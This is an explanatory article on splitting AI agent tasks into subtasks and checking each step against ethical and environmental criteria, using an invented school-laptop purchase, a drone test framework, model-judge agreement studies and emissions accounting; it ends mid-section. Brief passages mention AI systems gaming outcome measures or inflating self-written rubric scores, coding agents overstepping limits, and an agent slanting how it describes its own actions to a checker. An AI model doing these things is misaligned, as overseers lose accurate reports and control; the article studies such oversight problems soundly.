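# Splitting AI tasks into subtasks and checking each step against ethical and environmental criteria

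## What it means to split a task and check each step

Task decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks whose results help to complete it. *Task Decomposition*, by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, uses the standard example of summarising a book by summarising each chapter and then combining the chapter summaries. Decomposition is recursive when the subtasks are split in the same way, such as chapters into pages and pages into paragraphs, until each piece is easy enough to do directly. Combining the results is called recomposition, and the whole branching structure is called a task tree.

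AI systems now routinely work this way. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, reads the results and acts again. It can start fresh copies of itself and give each one a piece of the job. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the design behind frontier coding and research agents. A person or a program can also check each piece against a rule about, say, carbon emissions or forced labour before the work goes on. How useful these checks are depends on when approval of every step shows that the whole job is acceptable.

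### The general procedure

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, an OpenAI paper by Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), describes in an appendix a procedure of about ten lines for any task that can be split. The procedure takes a task and a list of subtasks already answered, each paired with its answer. The list starts empty.

1. A first function reads the task and the list and returns one of two verdicts. "Respond" means that the answers so far are enough. "Decompose" means that they are not, and comes with one new subtask.
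2. After "decompose", the procedure runs itself on the new subtask, with an empty list of its own. The subtask may split further, to any depth. Eventually an answer comes back.
3. The procedure adds the subtask and its answer to the list, then runs itself again on the original task with the longer list. This leads back to the first line.
4. After "respond", a second function writes the answer from the task and the list. For a task that was easy from the start the list is still empty, and the function simply answers.

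Wu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a research report on climate change interventions. The first subtask might be to list the most promising interventions. That is still too hard, so it is split again, and one of its own subtasks is to assess how effective reducing food waste would be. If a model can answer this directly, the answer is passed up one level, where the first function determines whether the list of interventions can now be written or needs another subtask, perhaps on how nations could coordinate. Nothing is passed to the top level until the list is finished.

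The first function returns one subtask at a time so that a later subtask can depend on an earlier answer. Little information passes from a subtask to the level above. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a closely related design, in which the model opens a separate context for a subproblem, works there and returns only the answer. The complete record of the run includes the working, but the parent context never receives it. A subtask could therefore reach a good answer by an objectionable route without any sign of it at the level above.

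No line of the procedure tests anything, either. Whatever answer comes back goes into the list as it is. Anyone who wants checks has to add them, and there are three natural places: between the proposal of a subtask and its execution, between the return of an answer and its entry into the list, and after the final answer. A test at that last place, on the combined result, is a whole-task check. (Nor does any line guarantee that the splitting ever stops. Working systems impose limits from outside.)

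### Who chooses the split, and what can run at once

In a fixed decomposition, a programmer writes the function that splits the task. Wu and colleagues devised the procedure for a book-summary system of this kind, in which ordinary code cuts any text above a length limit into chunks and the model only writes summaries. In a learned decomposition, the model splits the task. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a command that launches a new copy of the same model on a goal the agent has written. The agent decides when to delegate, what to ask for, in what format, and how to combine the answers. In one test environment, agents could delegate up to 6 levels deep during training and 12 in evaluation.

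Many designs fall in between. *EffGen* (2026) gives each query a complexity score and splits only the queries that reach a threshold. In *ReCAP* (2025), the model writes an ordered list of subtasks, attempts only the first, and then revises the rest based on the result.

Whether the split is fixed or learned strongly affects how steps can be checked. With a fixed split, the kinds of step are known before the system runs, so someone can write a criterion for each kind and test it in advance. With a learned split, the steps do not exist until the run is under way, so their criteria must either be very general or be written during the run. The system can also get the split itself wrong. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from a research non-profit, notes that task decomposition is itself another subtask. Lyu and colleagues object that a score for solving subtasks does not measure whether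 they were the right subtasks to create. If a plan leaves out an environmental assessment, for example, there is no assessment step for a checker to fail.

Subtasks also differ in whether they depend on each other's results. A common way to record this is to list each subtask with the ones it depends on. In the template in *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025), the second subtask depends on the first, and the third depends on both. *EffGen* shows these dependencies as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of arrows between subtasks with no loops. Independent subtasks can run in parallel, while dependent ones have to run in sequence. Gandhi and colleagues' agents can run subtasks either way.

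CeSIA lists three properties of a good decomposition: the subtasks are independent, they can be split further, and their results can be combined into a coherent solution. Wu and colleagues do not require independence, since their procedure handles one subtask at a time precisely to allow dependence. A survey, *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), uses this difference to separate two methods: one splits a task into mostly independent pieces and processes them simultaneously, while the other, process supervision, splits it into sequential pieces with dependencies. This distinction looks misplaced, because process supervision means giving training feedback on each intermediate step, and such feedback can also be given on steps that ran in parallel.

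Checking is harder when one step uses another's result. Suppose an early step underestimates a product's emissions and a later step correctly ranks products using that estimate. A checker who looks only at the ranking and accepts the estimate will find nothing wrong.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses a thought experiment to explore how far splitting can go. With a computer and 15 minutes, you could answer some questions. You could clearly answer more if, during those 15 minutes, you could delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, each as capable and motivated as you are. Each copy would also have 15 minutes to work, but would run so fast that you got its answer at once. If each copy could then delegate to 100 copies of its own, two rounds of delegation would already involve 10,100 assistants. None of them would work for more than 15 minutes or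 need to know what the whole project is about.

The factored cognition hypothesis is that hard thinking can be done in many small, mostly independent pieces. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) credits it to Stuhlmüller (2018). Ought treated the hypothesis as something to investigate, and Wu and colleagues also call it an open question how far natural tasks can be decomposed. Some tasks seem hard to split this way. Someone who solves a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook usually draws on concepts built up over weeks of easier problems, and it is hard to see how a crowd of newcomers with 15 minutes each would replace that.

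The hypothesis appealed to people who worried about how to supervise a system whose work is too long or too specialised for anyone to judge as a whole. If the work comes in small pieces, a person may be able to judge the pieces. *The spectrum* offers two further reasons for supervising the process instead of the outcome. Many important tasks, such as forecasting what a vaccine will do over decades, have no outcome to look at in time. Where an outcome measure does exist, a capable system may learn to game it. Ought's comparison is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, although they had no record of similar launches to go by. The same hope led to iterated amplification, in which a model learns to imitate answers that an overseer assembles from the model's own answers to subquestions.

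Ought concedes in its essay that training the whole system end to end on final results would do better on almost any single metric. Such training soon changes what the components do, until nobody can interpret them in isolation. This problem is as much economic as technical, and it makes it harder to check each step, because the checks need steps that mean something on their own.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it is a claim about ability, that the pieces can add up to a good answer. Part-to-complete generalisation is a separate hypothesis, that harmless pieces add up to a harmless whole. A system could satisfy the first hypothesis and still combine harmless pieces into a harmful whole.

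### What a step check is

A step is one subtask result or one action, whichever is the smallest unit under examination. A step check is a function of three things:

$$\text{check}(s, x, k)$$

Here *s* is the step, *x* is the context shown to the checker and *k* is the criterion. The output is a verdict (accept or reject) or a score, often between 0 and 1. The relevant criteria here are measurable quantities or rules that represent an ethical or environmental principle. The literature has no agreed name for them, and "responsibility metric" is just a description.

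The context available to the checker is easy to overlook, but it can change the result of a check even when the step and the criterion stay the same. Suppose the step is to pay an invoice and the criterion is that the council pays only what it owes. A checker who has only the invoice and the purchase order accepts the payment, but one who also has last week's bank statement rejects it, because the statement shows that the invoice has already been paid.

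Lyu and colleagues provide an unusually explicit example of a step check. Before a parent agent hands over a subtask, it writes a rubric, a short set of success criteria in ordinary language, with weights *w* that add up to 1. The rubric is then frozen, so that nobody can fit the criteria to the work afterwards. Once the child has finished, a separate run of the same model reads the child's actions and the final state and gives each criterion a score *c* between 0 and 1. The step's score is

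$$\text{score} = g \times (w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_nc_n)$$

where the gate *g* is 1 if the child completed the subtask and 0 if it did not. These criteria are about competence, but a responsibility metric could take the same form.

A check can do three different jobs, and a check that is adequate for one may be useless for another.

A check can block an action before it takes effect. A model that does this for another model's proposed actions is a guard model. *The spectrum* outlines this arrangement, in which one component suggests an action and gives reasons for it, and another looks for errors and catches them before they matter. A blocking check has to predict the action's consequences, and it has to be quick because the work cannot continue until it finishes. A wrong acceptance may be irreversible, and too many wrong rejections keep the system from getting anything done.

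It can also supply a reward in training. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* distinguishes feedback on each individual step (process supervision) from feedback on the final result (outcome supervision). Gandhi and colleagues reward every node of the task tree, each node being one copy of the agent at work on one task:

$$R = \text{own success} + \lambda \times \text{average success of the children}$$

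With λ at 0.4, an agent that solves its own task while two of its four children succeed gets 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. The formula averages the children's success because, if it counted successful children instead, an agent could collect more reward by spawning more of them. In general, training pushes a model towards whatever the check measures, including the check's flaws. This risk is greater in Lyu and colleagues' system, where the same model writes the criteria and does the work. They argue that rewarding both through task success could inflate the rubric scores without improving the work, so they train the writing of criteria against outcomes that a separate verifier or judge has confirmed. Even a good training reward only changes what the model tends to do later, and does not stop the bad step that earned the low score.

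Finally, a check can serve as an audit after the fact. Wu and colleagues point out that a person with access to the task tree can trace a claim in the final summary down, level by level, to the original text. An auditor has time and may know how things turned out, but any harm has already happened. Audits also usually cover only a sample, and a random audit of one step in twenty will miss a single bad step 95 per cent of the time. The jobs can overlap. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* describes a hypothetical AI that prints out its plan as nested steps (1, then 1.1, then 1.1.1), while people periodically pick a random printout, judge it carefully and use the judgement as a training signal.

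### An invented case: 1,000 school laptops

Suppose a council asks an AI system to buy 1,000 laptops for its schools. The council sets three conditions. Total emissions must stay under 250 tonnes of CO2 equivalent (a unit that expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect). No forced labour may enter into the making of the laptops. And the system must treat bidders fairly. The case is made up, figures and rules included. One possible task tree looks like this:

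- Buy 1,000 laptops
  - 1 Write the specification
    - 1.1 Find out what the schools need
    - 1.2 Set minimum requirements
  - 2 Invite bids
    - 2.1 List possible suppliers
    - 2.2 Send the invitation and answer suppliers' questions
  - 3 Assess the bids, with one branch for each bidder
    - 3.1 Check price and delivery dates
    - 3.2 Estimate emissions per laptop
    - 3.3 Examine the evidence on labour in the supply chain
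  - 4 Rank the bids and choose
  - 5 Place the orders

The branches under step 3 can run in parallel. Step 4 can start only after they all finish, and step 5 only after step 4. Checks could be placed at several points.

| Step | Criterion | Context the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 Requirements | No requirement that favours one maker without good reason | The draft and the range of laptops on sale |
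| 2.2 Answers to suppliers | The same information for every bidder | All messages to all bidders |
| 3.2 Emissions estimate | The same method for every bid | The method, the data and the other estimates |
| 3.3 Labour evidence | No sign of forced labour | Records on factories and their own suppliers |
| 5 Orders | Total emissions under 250 tonnes | This order and every earlier one |

Steps 2.2 and 5 need blocking checks because a message or an order is hard to take back. The system can redo the internal estimates under step 3, so a check there could come later or feed into training. An auditor would want the record of everything.

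The emissions cap shows what the context column is for. Suppose the system places five orders of 200 laptops, each order accounting for 52 tonnes. A checker with only the fifth order and the cap compares 52 with 250 and accepts the order. A checker who also has the first four orders adds their 208 tonnes, gets 260, and rejects it. Turning the cap into a limit of 250 kilograms per laptop would have stopped the first order without this context, because these laptops account for 260 kilograms each. But that rule is stricter than the council's, since it would also forbid a mix of higher- and lower-emission models that stays under the cap in total.

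The ban on forced labour also fails if the check is a weighted score. If price has a weight of 0.5, emissions 0.3 and labour 0.2, a bid that is perfect on price and emissions but fails outright on labour still scores 0.8. A ban has to work like the gate Lyu and colleagues use, where a failure brings the whole score to zero regardless of the other criteria.

Fairness is the hardest of the three to check. An answer to one supplier's question about battery life is harmless in itself, but it becomes unfair if the other suppliers never receive it, and the message doesn't show whether they did.

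## Turning ethical principles into checks on a single step

Someone has to turn a principle such as "treat bidders fairly" into a question with a definite answer about a particular message or order before a checker can apply it. Two recent proposals describe how to do this, one tested on a simulated military drone and one aimed at systems such as hospital triage.

### From a principle to an observable

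*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for testing autonomous systems, funded by the US military research agency DARPA. It starts from five principles that the Defense Innovation Board recommended to the US Department of Defense in 2019: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The framework breaks each principle into key attributes, which are testable criteria for a particular mission. It then breaks each key attribute into behaviours, and each behaviour into observables, which are quantities a simulator can log. For the drone in the paper, the five principles became 43 key attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observables. One item can belong to several items above it, so the structure is a graph rather than a simple tree.

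One path through the graph fits most naturally under the principle of reliability. Its key attribute is object detection, its behaviour is detecting the objects that matter for the task, and its observable is detecting a specific vehicle. The drone passes if it detects the vehicle in half of the camera frames that show it, counting only detections with a confidence of 0.35 or more from the drone's vision software.

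Both numbers are choices. Reliability does not have to mean half of the frames, and someone worried about mistaking an ambulance for a target might want nearly all of them. Diller and colleagues note that breaking principles down into measurements can be subjective and vary with the use case.

A pass also earns more points under harder conditions. For vehicle detection, the framework rates four conditions (hours from solar noon, rain, fog and altitude) from 10 to 100 and takes the lowest rating as the difficulty of the test. If the drone flies at 3,000 metres, five hours from noon, in level 2 fog and level 1 rain, altitude and hours from noon both rate 50 or more, fog rates 30 and rain rates 20, so the difficulty is 20. Using the lowest rating is cautious because the drone never gets more credit than the easiest condition supports. But it also means that on a day without rain the difficulty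 cannot rise above 10, however thick the fog.

These tests happen in simulation before deployment, so they do not block anything in a live run. Still, an observable has the same three parts as a step check.

### How the scores combine

An observable that passes gets the difficulty of the test as its score, plus or minus a small adjustment for beating or missing the threshold. An observable that fails gets no score at all. Every item higher up then gets two numbers:

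$$\text{score} = \text{lowest score among the children that succeeded}$$

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{number of children that succeeded}}{\text{number of children}}$$

Diller and colleagues work through an example with one key attribute and two behaviours. Observables 1 and 2 feed the first behaviour, and observable 3 feeds the second.

| | Observable 1 | Observable 2 | Observable 3 | Score of key attribute | Confidence |
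|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 30 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 3 of 3 |
| Run 2 | fail | 80 | 50 | 50 | 2 of 3 |

The drone did worse in the second run, but its score rose from 30 to 50. This happened because Observable 1, which had kept the minimum low, was left out of the calculation once it failed. Averaged over both runs, the score is 40 and the confidence is 83 per cent. Diller and colleagues chose this design to keep successes and failures separate, and the drop in confidence does record the failure. But anyone who reads or rewards only the score will favour a system that fails the easy tests.

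The written rule and the worked example also calculate confidence differently. Under the rule, confidence is the share of an item's direct children that have a score. A behaviour needs only one success to have a score, so both behaviours in run 2 have one. The key attribute would therefore get 2 out of 2, and its confidence would not reflect the failure. The example counts observables instead, which seems better. Much can depend on a small detail of a composition rule (a statement of how values on the parts determine the value on the whole).

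Testing with the framework revealed an important failure in a drone across 215 simulated configurations. The drone ran a simple program that searched for assets such as a mobile radar and reported them. It did well at classifying civilian bystanders and enemies, detecting objects and completing the mission, but even in easy conditions it did badly at holding back from marking targets near bystanders. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy the drone where bystanders are likely. The failure was visible because restraint near bystanders had its own score, whereas an average over the mission could easily have hidden it. The experiment covered one simple agent and one type of mission, so it is weak evidence of how common such failures are. For each new use, people who know both robotics and the field in question must also build the graph by hand, and some properties, such as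 whether a physical kill switch works, cannot be tested in simulation.

### Values as limits

Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, proposes to write values as constraints, each with a metric and a threshold. His main example is fairness in a system that decides which hospital patients need urgent care. He first splits fairness into parts: equal access, similar error rates for different groups, and no disproportionate harm to people at high risk. He then picks indicators for each part, such as the false-negative rate (FNR), the share of urgent patients whom the system wrongly classes as not urgent. Finally he sets a limit on the gap between any two groups *i* and *j*:

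$$|\text{FNR}_i - \text{FNR}_j| \le \epsilon$$

If the system misses 8 of 100 urgent patients in one group and 15 of 100 in another, the gap in miss rates is 0.07, which breaches a limit of ε = 0.05.

An illustrative scorecard sets thresholds for other values. Fairness drift, which measures how far the system's predictions for a group have moved from their starting point, must be at most 0.05. "Autonomy preservation" must be at least 0.80. One definition of this is the share of decisions that a person could meaningfully review, override or contest, so at most 200 decisions in 1,000 may be purely automatic. Basir also defines it by counting forced and irreversible actions among all user actions, so a system could meet the 0.80 threshold under one definition and miss it under the other.

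A breach of any one limit triggers a response, such as returning to an earlier version or adding human review. As with the ban on forced labour, a good score elsewhere cannot offset the breach. Basir computes these signals over a rolling window of decisions, so most of them do not assess individual outputs, except for a gate that sends a case to a person when the system's uncertainty is too high. The scheme is still a design, with case studies on paper and reference implementations left to future work.

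### What information a criterion needs

The two proposals sort criteria by principle. For checking steps it is more useful to sort them by what the checker has to see.

A checker can often tell from a step alone whether it breaks a ban. Suppose the council forbids its purchasing system to ask bidders for gifts. A draft message that asks a supplier for ten free tablets breaks the rule, and the checker doesn't need earlier messages to see that. But some bans concern acts that happen outside the step. Forced labour, which the council also bans, takes place in a factory, and the order form looks the same whether or not the factory uses it.

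To check for consent and disclosure, a checker needs the history of the exchange. Suppose a supplier asks why the laptops must work with screen readers, and the system drafts a reply naming a school with several blind pupils. The reply may be fine if the school agreed to this last week, but it is a breach of confidence if the school did not agree or has since changed its mind. Similarly, if a supplier should know that it is dealing with an AI system, the first message may have told it so, but a checker who sees only the fifth message cannot tell.

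Checking fairness between groups requires many decisions. Suppose the council wants small firms to have the same chance as large ones. If the system wrongly rejects one small firm's bid because a certificate looks out of date, that mistake alone shows nothing about bias. But if over a year it wrongly rejects 12 of 40 sound bids from small firms and 2 of 40 from large ones, the rates are 30 and 5 per cent, and small firms are not getting the same chance. The laptop purchase alone could not show this. With four sound bids from each group, one wrongful rejection changes a group's rate by 25 percentage points, so a check that allows a 5-point gap would fail at the first mistake and otherwise reveal nothing.

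More context will fix a check on consent, provided that someone kept the record. It will not turn group fairness into a property of one step. What a step check can do there is enforce a substitute, such as using the same procedure for every certificate, and leave the rates to an audit. (Emissions budgets also depend on a running total, though there each step at least adds a definite amount.)

### Four kinds of checker

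| Checker | What it can judge | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Anything a program can compute from the record, such as a total or a missing document | Almost nothing per check | Misses whatever its author did not foresee |
| Trained classifier | Patterns that recur in many labelled examples | High at the start, low per check | Follows the old policy until someone retrains it |
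| Language model with a written rubric | New or subtle criteria that someone can state in words | Computation and delay at every check | Changes its verdict with the wording, loses track in long records |
| Human reviewer | Contested cases, and whether the criterion makes sense | Usually the highest per check | Disagrees with other reviewers |

Real systems mix these. The vehicle test above applies a fixed rule (half of the frames) to the output of a trained classifier (the vision software).

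OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains the difference between the two middle rows. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It has to infer the policy behind the labels, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. The gpt-oss-safeguard models read the policy together with the content and give a verdict with their reasoning, so a developer can change the policy by editing its text. This flexibility takes more computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16 per cent of total compute for this kind of safety reasoning.

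Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than the flexible checker, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). When the larger model had to apply several policies at once, it got every verdict right on 46.3 per cent of inputs, compared with 52.2 per cent for OpenAI's internal version. This test is harsh because a single wrong verdict counts as a failure. If there were ten policies with independent errors, a model that was right 92.6 per cent of the time on each would score about 46 per cent. But a step in a real purchase may also have to satisfy several criteria together, and small error rates add up in the same way. OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy, so an auditor should not treat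 it as a faithful record of why a step passed.

To save money, OpenAI first runs a small, fast classifier, tuned to miss few problems, and passes what it flags to a slower model. Sometimes the slower model checks the output while the user is already receiving it, and intervenes if it finds a problem. That may be acceptable for a chat, but a payment has to wait for the result of the check.

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared the cost and performance of models and paid reviewers at judging whether videos were suitable for advertisers. The two best models reached an F1 score of 0.91 (a combined measure of how many violations a checker finds and how many of its alarms are correct) for $28 and $56. All the models cost much less than the reviewers. More expensive models were not always better, as one cost $419 and scored 0.87.

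The usual compromise is to let a model handle most cases and send the doubtful ones to a person. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) compares the cost of a human review with the cost of a mistake, and its sensitivity analysis assumes a ratio between 0.4 and 0.9. If the reviewer is always right, a review is worth its cost when the chance of a mistake is higher than that ratio. The ratio should be far lower for an irreversible order. If a bad order costs the council 100 times as much as a review, a person should check every order with more than a 1 per cent chance of error. This only works if the model estimates its own chance of error accurately.

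### How far model judges agree with people

On clear questions with a written rubric, model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators labelled whether model responses violated specific rules. The model judge agreed with them 86.7 per cent of the time, and pairs of annotators agreed 88.9 per cent of the time. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 on 500 short ethical cases. The models matched the majority of human annotators on 88.3 to 88.9 per cent of cases, and agreement among the annotators was 88.1 per cent. This second comparison slightly favours the models, because a majority verdict varies less than an individual one.

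High agreement can be worthless when violations are rare. Suppose two checkers look at 100 steps, and each flags two, but never the same ones. They agree on 96 steps and have found nothing in common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *P*ₒ with the agreement expected by chance, *P*ₑ:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here chance alone gives an agreement of 0.9608, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about −0.02. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. The judge in *EUDAIMONIA* had a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.76 between people. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which covers coding agents that overstep their limits, reports 0.85 for one model judge on file reading but values from −0.02 to 0.37 on its other metrics. Those values are lower partly because violations are rare, as in the example. The disagreements also cluster in runs with very long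 logs, and the researchers suspect that the judges fail to track cumulative resource use. If so, a simple remedy is to compute the total with a fixed rule and include it in the judge's input.

People and models can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. Machidon and colleagues asked both which moral principles applied in a range of cases. In everyday cases, the overlap between a person's list and a model's (principles on both lists divided by principles on either) averaged 0.35, but the overlap between two people was only 0.42. In cases about duties and excuses, annotators named promise-keeping more often than any other principle, and models named it far less often. In one case, a driver says he need not pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse, but most annotators called it irrelevant to the toll, while every model called it morally wrong. Judging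 whether someone kept a promise, like judging consent, requires knowing what happened earlier, so model judges may be weak on criteria of this kind. The evidence is thin, since the study used five annotators from one part of Europe and one way of prompting.

Models match human moral judgements less closely when people disagree with each other. For 1,618 dilemmas from an online advice forum, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of model answers that did. The shares were close when nearly everyone agreed but differed by about 0.3 when opinion was evenly split. In those split cases, even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable", which is the wrong default for a check that can block a step. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that models also tend to give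 a single firm recommendation about which patient should receive an organ, even where people persistently disagree. Training on a small number of human decisions made the models express more indecision, though not reliably in the right cases. A step check on a contested matter therefore needs a third verdict, "ask a person", and rules for when to use it that do not rely only on the uncertainty the model expresses.

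A model's verdict also depends on how the situation is described. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models from 2024 and 2025 different versions of nearly 3,000 everyday conflicts. Small edits changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, about as many as changed when the same question was asked again. Changing the narrative point of view while keeping the facts intact changed 24.3 per cent. The format of the question mattered even more. When the researchers changed the order of verdict and explanation or moved the instructions, verdicts agreed only 67.6 per cent of the time. Newer models may be steadier, and family quarrels are harder to judge than most purchasing steps. Even so, an agent that describes its own action to a checker chooses the point of view, so it is safer to give the checker the raw log. It is also safer to use the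 same question format for every step before comparing scores.

Human judgements also vary. In the same study, two annotators agreed on 66.1 per cent of free-form model answers when sorting them into five categories of blame, and on 88.7 per cent when deciding only whether the answer blamed the narrator. A rubric with a few yes-or-no questions will usually give more consistent results than a fine scale, whoever applies it.

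### Can a single output be responsible?

A more basic objection is that checks on single steps measure the wrong thing. Stahl (2023), in *Embedding responsibility in intelligent systems*, treats responsibility as a question of who must answer for an outcome. He argues that AI systems combine people, technology and institutions, and that one can rarely trace an outcome clearly to a single component. In his example of software that detects financial fraud, a developer answers for the quality of the code and perhaps for reducing bias, the company for contracts and data protection, and a regulator for setting and enforcing expectations. These duties depend on each other, so responsibility depends on whether the whole network ensures that somebody can answer for the outcome. Stahl calls arranging this "meta-responsibility". It requires clear boundaries, shared knowledge (technical, legal and ethical)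 and adaptable governance.

He does not discuss step checks, but his argument applies to them. Suppose every laptop order passes its checks and a newspaper then finds forced labour at a factory. The check results do not establish whether the official who decided which evidence was enough, the firm that supplied the AI system, or the laptop maker should be held responsible. The cause may also lie outside the steps. For example, the council may have demanded delivery in three weeks, which only suppliers using forced labour could manage.

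Defenders of metrics can accept most of this, since a pass means only that a step met its criterion. They can also point out that Stahl still holds programmers responsible for their code and companies for the systems they use, and that he counts technical research among the knowledge a responsible network needs. A record of who set each threshold and which steps came close to it makes it easier to hold someone to account. Even a council that accepts his whole argument still has to decide whether to send the order.

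Basir tries to join the two views by giving a board authority over the thresholds, with a council for affected groups and an officer for appeals. He admits that without trained auditors, clear escalation paths and appeal procedures, even a well-instrumented system can decay into "symbolic compliance". The objection is therefore strong against anyone who treats a full set of passes as proof that the organisation behaved responsibly. It is much weaker against the checks themselves, so long as a named person owns each criterion and can change both it and the delivery date.

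## Measuring environmental effects step by step

Emissions seem to be the easiest criterion to check step by step because, unlike fairness or consent, they can be measured in tonnes and added across steps. The sum can still leave out steps that nobody listed, and a task can meet the limit on each step yet exceed a limit on the total.

A system that buys laptops has two footprints. The first comes from making, delivering, using and scrapping the laptops it chooses. The second comes from its own computing, including every model call that splits the task or checks a step. The council's 250-tonne cap applies to the laptops' emissions.

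### Adding up a supply chain

Analysts usually estimate the footprint of a product with a life-cycle assessment. *Accounting for environmental awareness in wheat production through Life Cycle Assessment* (2026) sets out the four phases in the international standard: define the goal and scope, take an inventory, assess the impact, interpret the results. For the inventory, an analyst lists what goes into a product and separates what comes straight from nature from what comes out of another production process. Each of those processes then needs an inventory of its own, and so do its inputs. In its simplest form the result is a sum over processes:

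$$E = \sum_i q_i f_i$$

Here *q* is the amount of process *i* that the product needs and *f* is the emissions per unit of that process. If a laptop needs 0.2 kilograms of aluminium and each kilogram causes 10 kilograms of emissions, the aluminium contributes 2 kilograms of emissions.

Tracing environmental effects through a supply chain is like recursively splitting a task into subtasks, and it has the same problem of when to stop. The chip factory needs machines, the machine maker needs steel, and the steelworks needs lorries and accountants. At some point the analyst draws a boundary and counts everything beyond it as zero. The resulting underestimate is called truncation error.

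Lenzen, in *Uncertainty in IO-based LCI*, estimated its size from Australian data with input-output analysis, which starts from national accounts of what each industry buys from every other. Let *A* hold the purchases per dollar of output and *Q* the direct energy use or emissions per dollar. The full footprint per dollar is then

$$M = Q(I - A)^{-1} = Q(I + A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots)$$

The first term covers emissions from the product's own factory, the second those from its suppliers, the third those from their suppliers, and so on without end. In an economy with a single industry that emits 1 kilogram per dollar of output and spends 60 cents of each dollar on its own product, the full footprint is 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 kilograms. An analyst who stops after two rounds of suppliers counts 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96 kilograms, or 78 per cent of the full footprint.

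Lenzen found a similar pattern in real industries. Two rounds involve about 10,000 chains of inputs, but the inventory of energy use is only 50 to 80 per cent complete. Electricity generation is an exception, because its inventory is acceptably complete after about 100 direct suppliers.

Later estimates vary widely. In *Hybridization of complete PLCA and MRIO databases*, Agez, Wood and colleagues (2020) used a world input-output table to fill gaps in ecoinvent, a large database of production processes. This raised the median climate footprint by 7 per cent and the mean by 14 per cent. They expect larger corrections as more of the gaps become traceable. The earlier studies they review mostly found larger increases, such as 50 to 70 per cent for five services and 20 to 75 per cent for a group of products that included desktop computers. In *Correcting remaining truncations in hybrid life cycle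 assessment database compilation*, Agez, Muller and colleagues (2022) put the average increase from such merged databases at 14 to 32 per cent. Their further corrections, which also cover other kinds of environmental damage, range from a few per cent to a threefold increase for single processes.

Suppose the council's system adds up the listed processes for 1,000 laptops and gets 240 tonnes. The purchase could still exceed the cap because of processes the list leaves out.

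| Assumption about omissions | Corrected total |
|---|---|
| Nothing is missing | 240 tonnes |
| Median correction in ecoinvent (plus 7 per cent) | 257 tonnes |
| Mean correction in ecoinvent (plus 14 per cent) | 274 tonnes |
| A fifth of the true total is missing | 300 tonnes |
| Half of the true total is missing | 480 tonnes |

An omission of just over 4 per cent is enough to break the cap, and a step checker will not find it, because the figure for every listed process may be correct. *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input‐Output Analysis* (Ward, Wenz and colleagues, 2018) found that stricter rules about which small inputs to leave out reduce the error from such omissions only slightly. It also found that estimates of this error depend heavily on modelling choices, which is a reason not to treat any row of the table as the right one for laptops.

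There is even evidence that the correction could make a laptop's estimate less accurate. Input-output tables use industry averages, so they treat a laptop as an average product of the computer industry. Yang and colleagues argued in 2017 that this averaging can cause a larger error than truncation does. A reply, *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results*, accepts their proof of concept but questions how well it represents real economies. More recently, *Environmental Impact of Machinery and Equipment*, by Liu, Jiang and Hertwich, compared ecoinvent with input-output models for this group of products, which includes computers. The ecoinvent figures varied widely and were often higher, although truncation should have made them too low. Some of that gap may come from the prices used to convert emissions per item into emissions per euro. Still, automatically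 adding 14 per cent to every laptop's estimate would be hard to defend.

Individual entries in Lenzen's tables had errors of 20 to 80 per cent, but the footprints he calculated from them had errors of only about 10 to 20 per cent, because many overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Omissions don't cancel out, because they all make the total too low. A system that has no data for a step should therefore enter a rough estimate and mark it as rough, since leaving the line blank counts the step's effect as zero.

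Omissions can also distort a ranking of bids. Lenzen warns that two products traced to the same depth may not be comparable, because one supply chain may be nearly complete at that depth and the other not. Using the same method for every bid, as in the laptop example, is probably enough to compare two similar new laptops. But if one bidder offers refurbished machines, more of the work lies in services such as testing and repair, where the reviewed studies found large gaps, so the same method could understate that bid's environmental effects.

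### Splitting the cap

Suppose the estimates are complete and correct, and the council only has to enforce its cap. It could divide the 250 tonnes evenly among five life-cycle stages, giving each stage 50 tonnes.

| Stage | Emissions (tonnes) | Limit (tonnes) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 15 | 50 | Pass |
| Manufacturing | 200 | 50 | Fail |
| Delivery | 5 | 50 | Pass |
| Use | 18 | 50 | Pass |
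| Disposal | 2 | 50 | Pass |
| Whole purchase | 240 | 250 | Pass |

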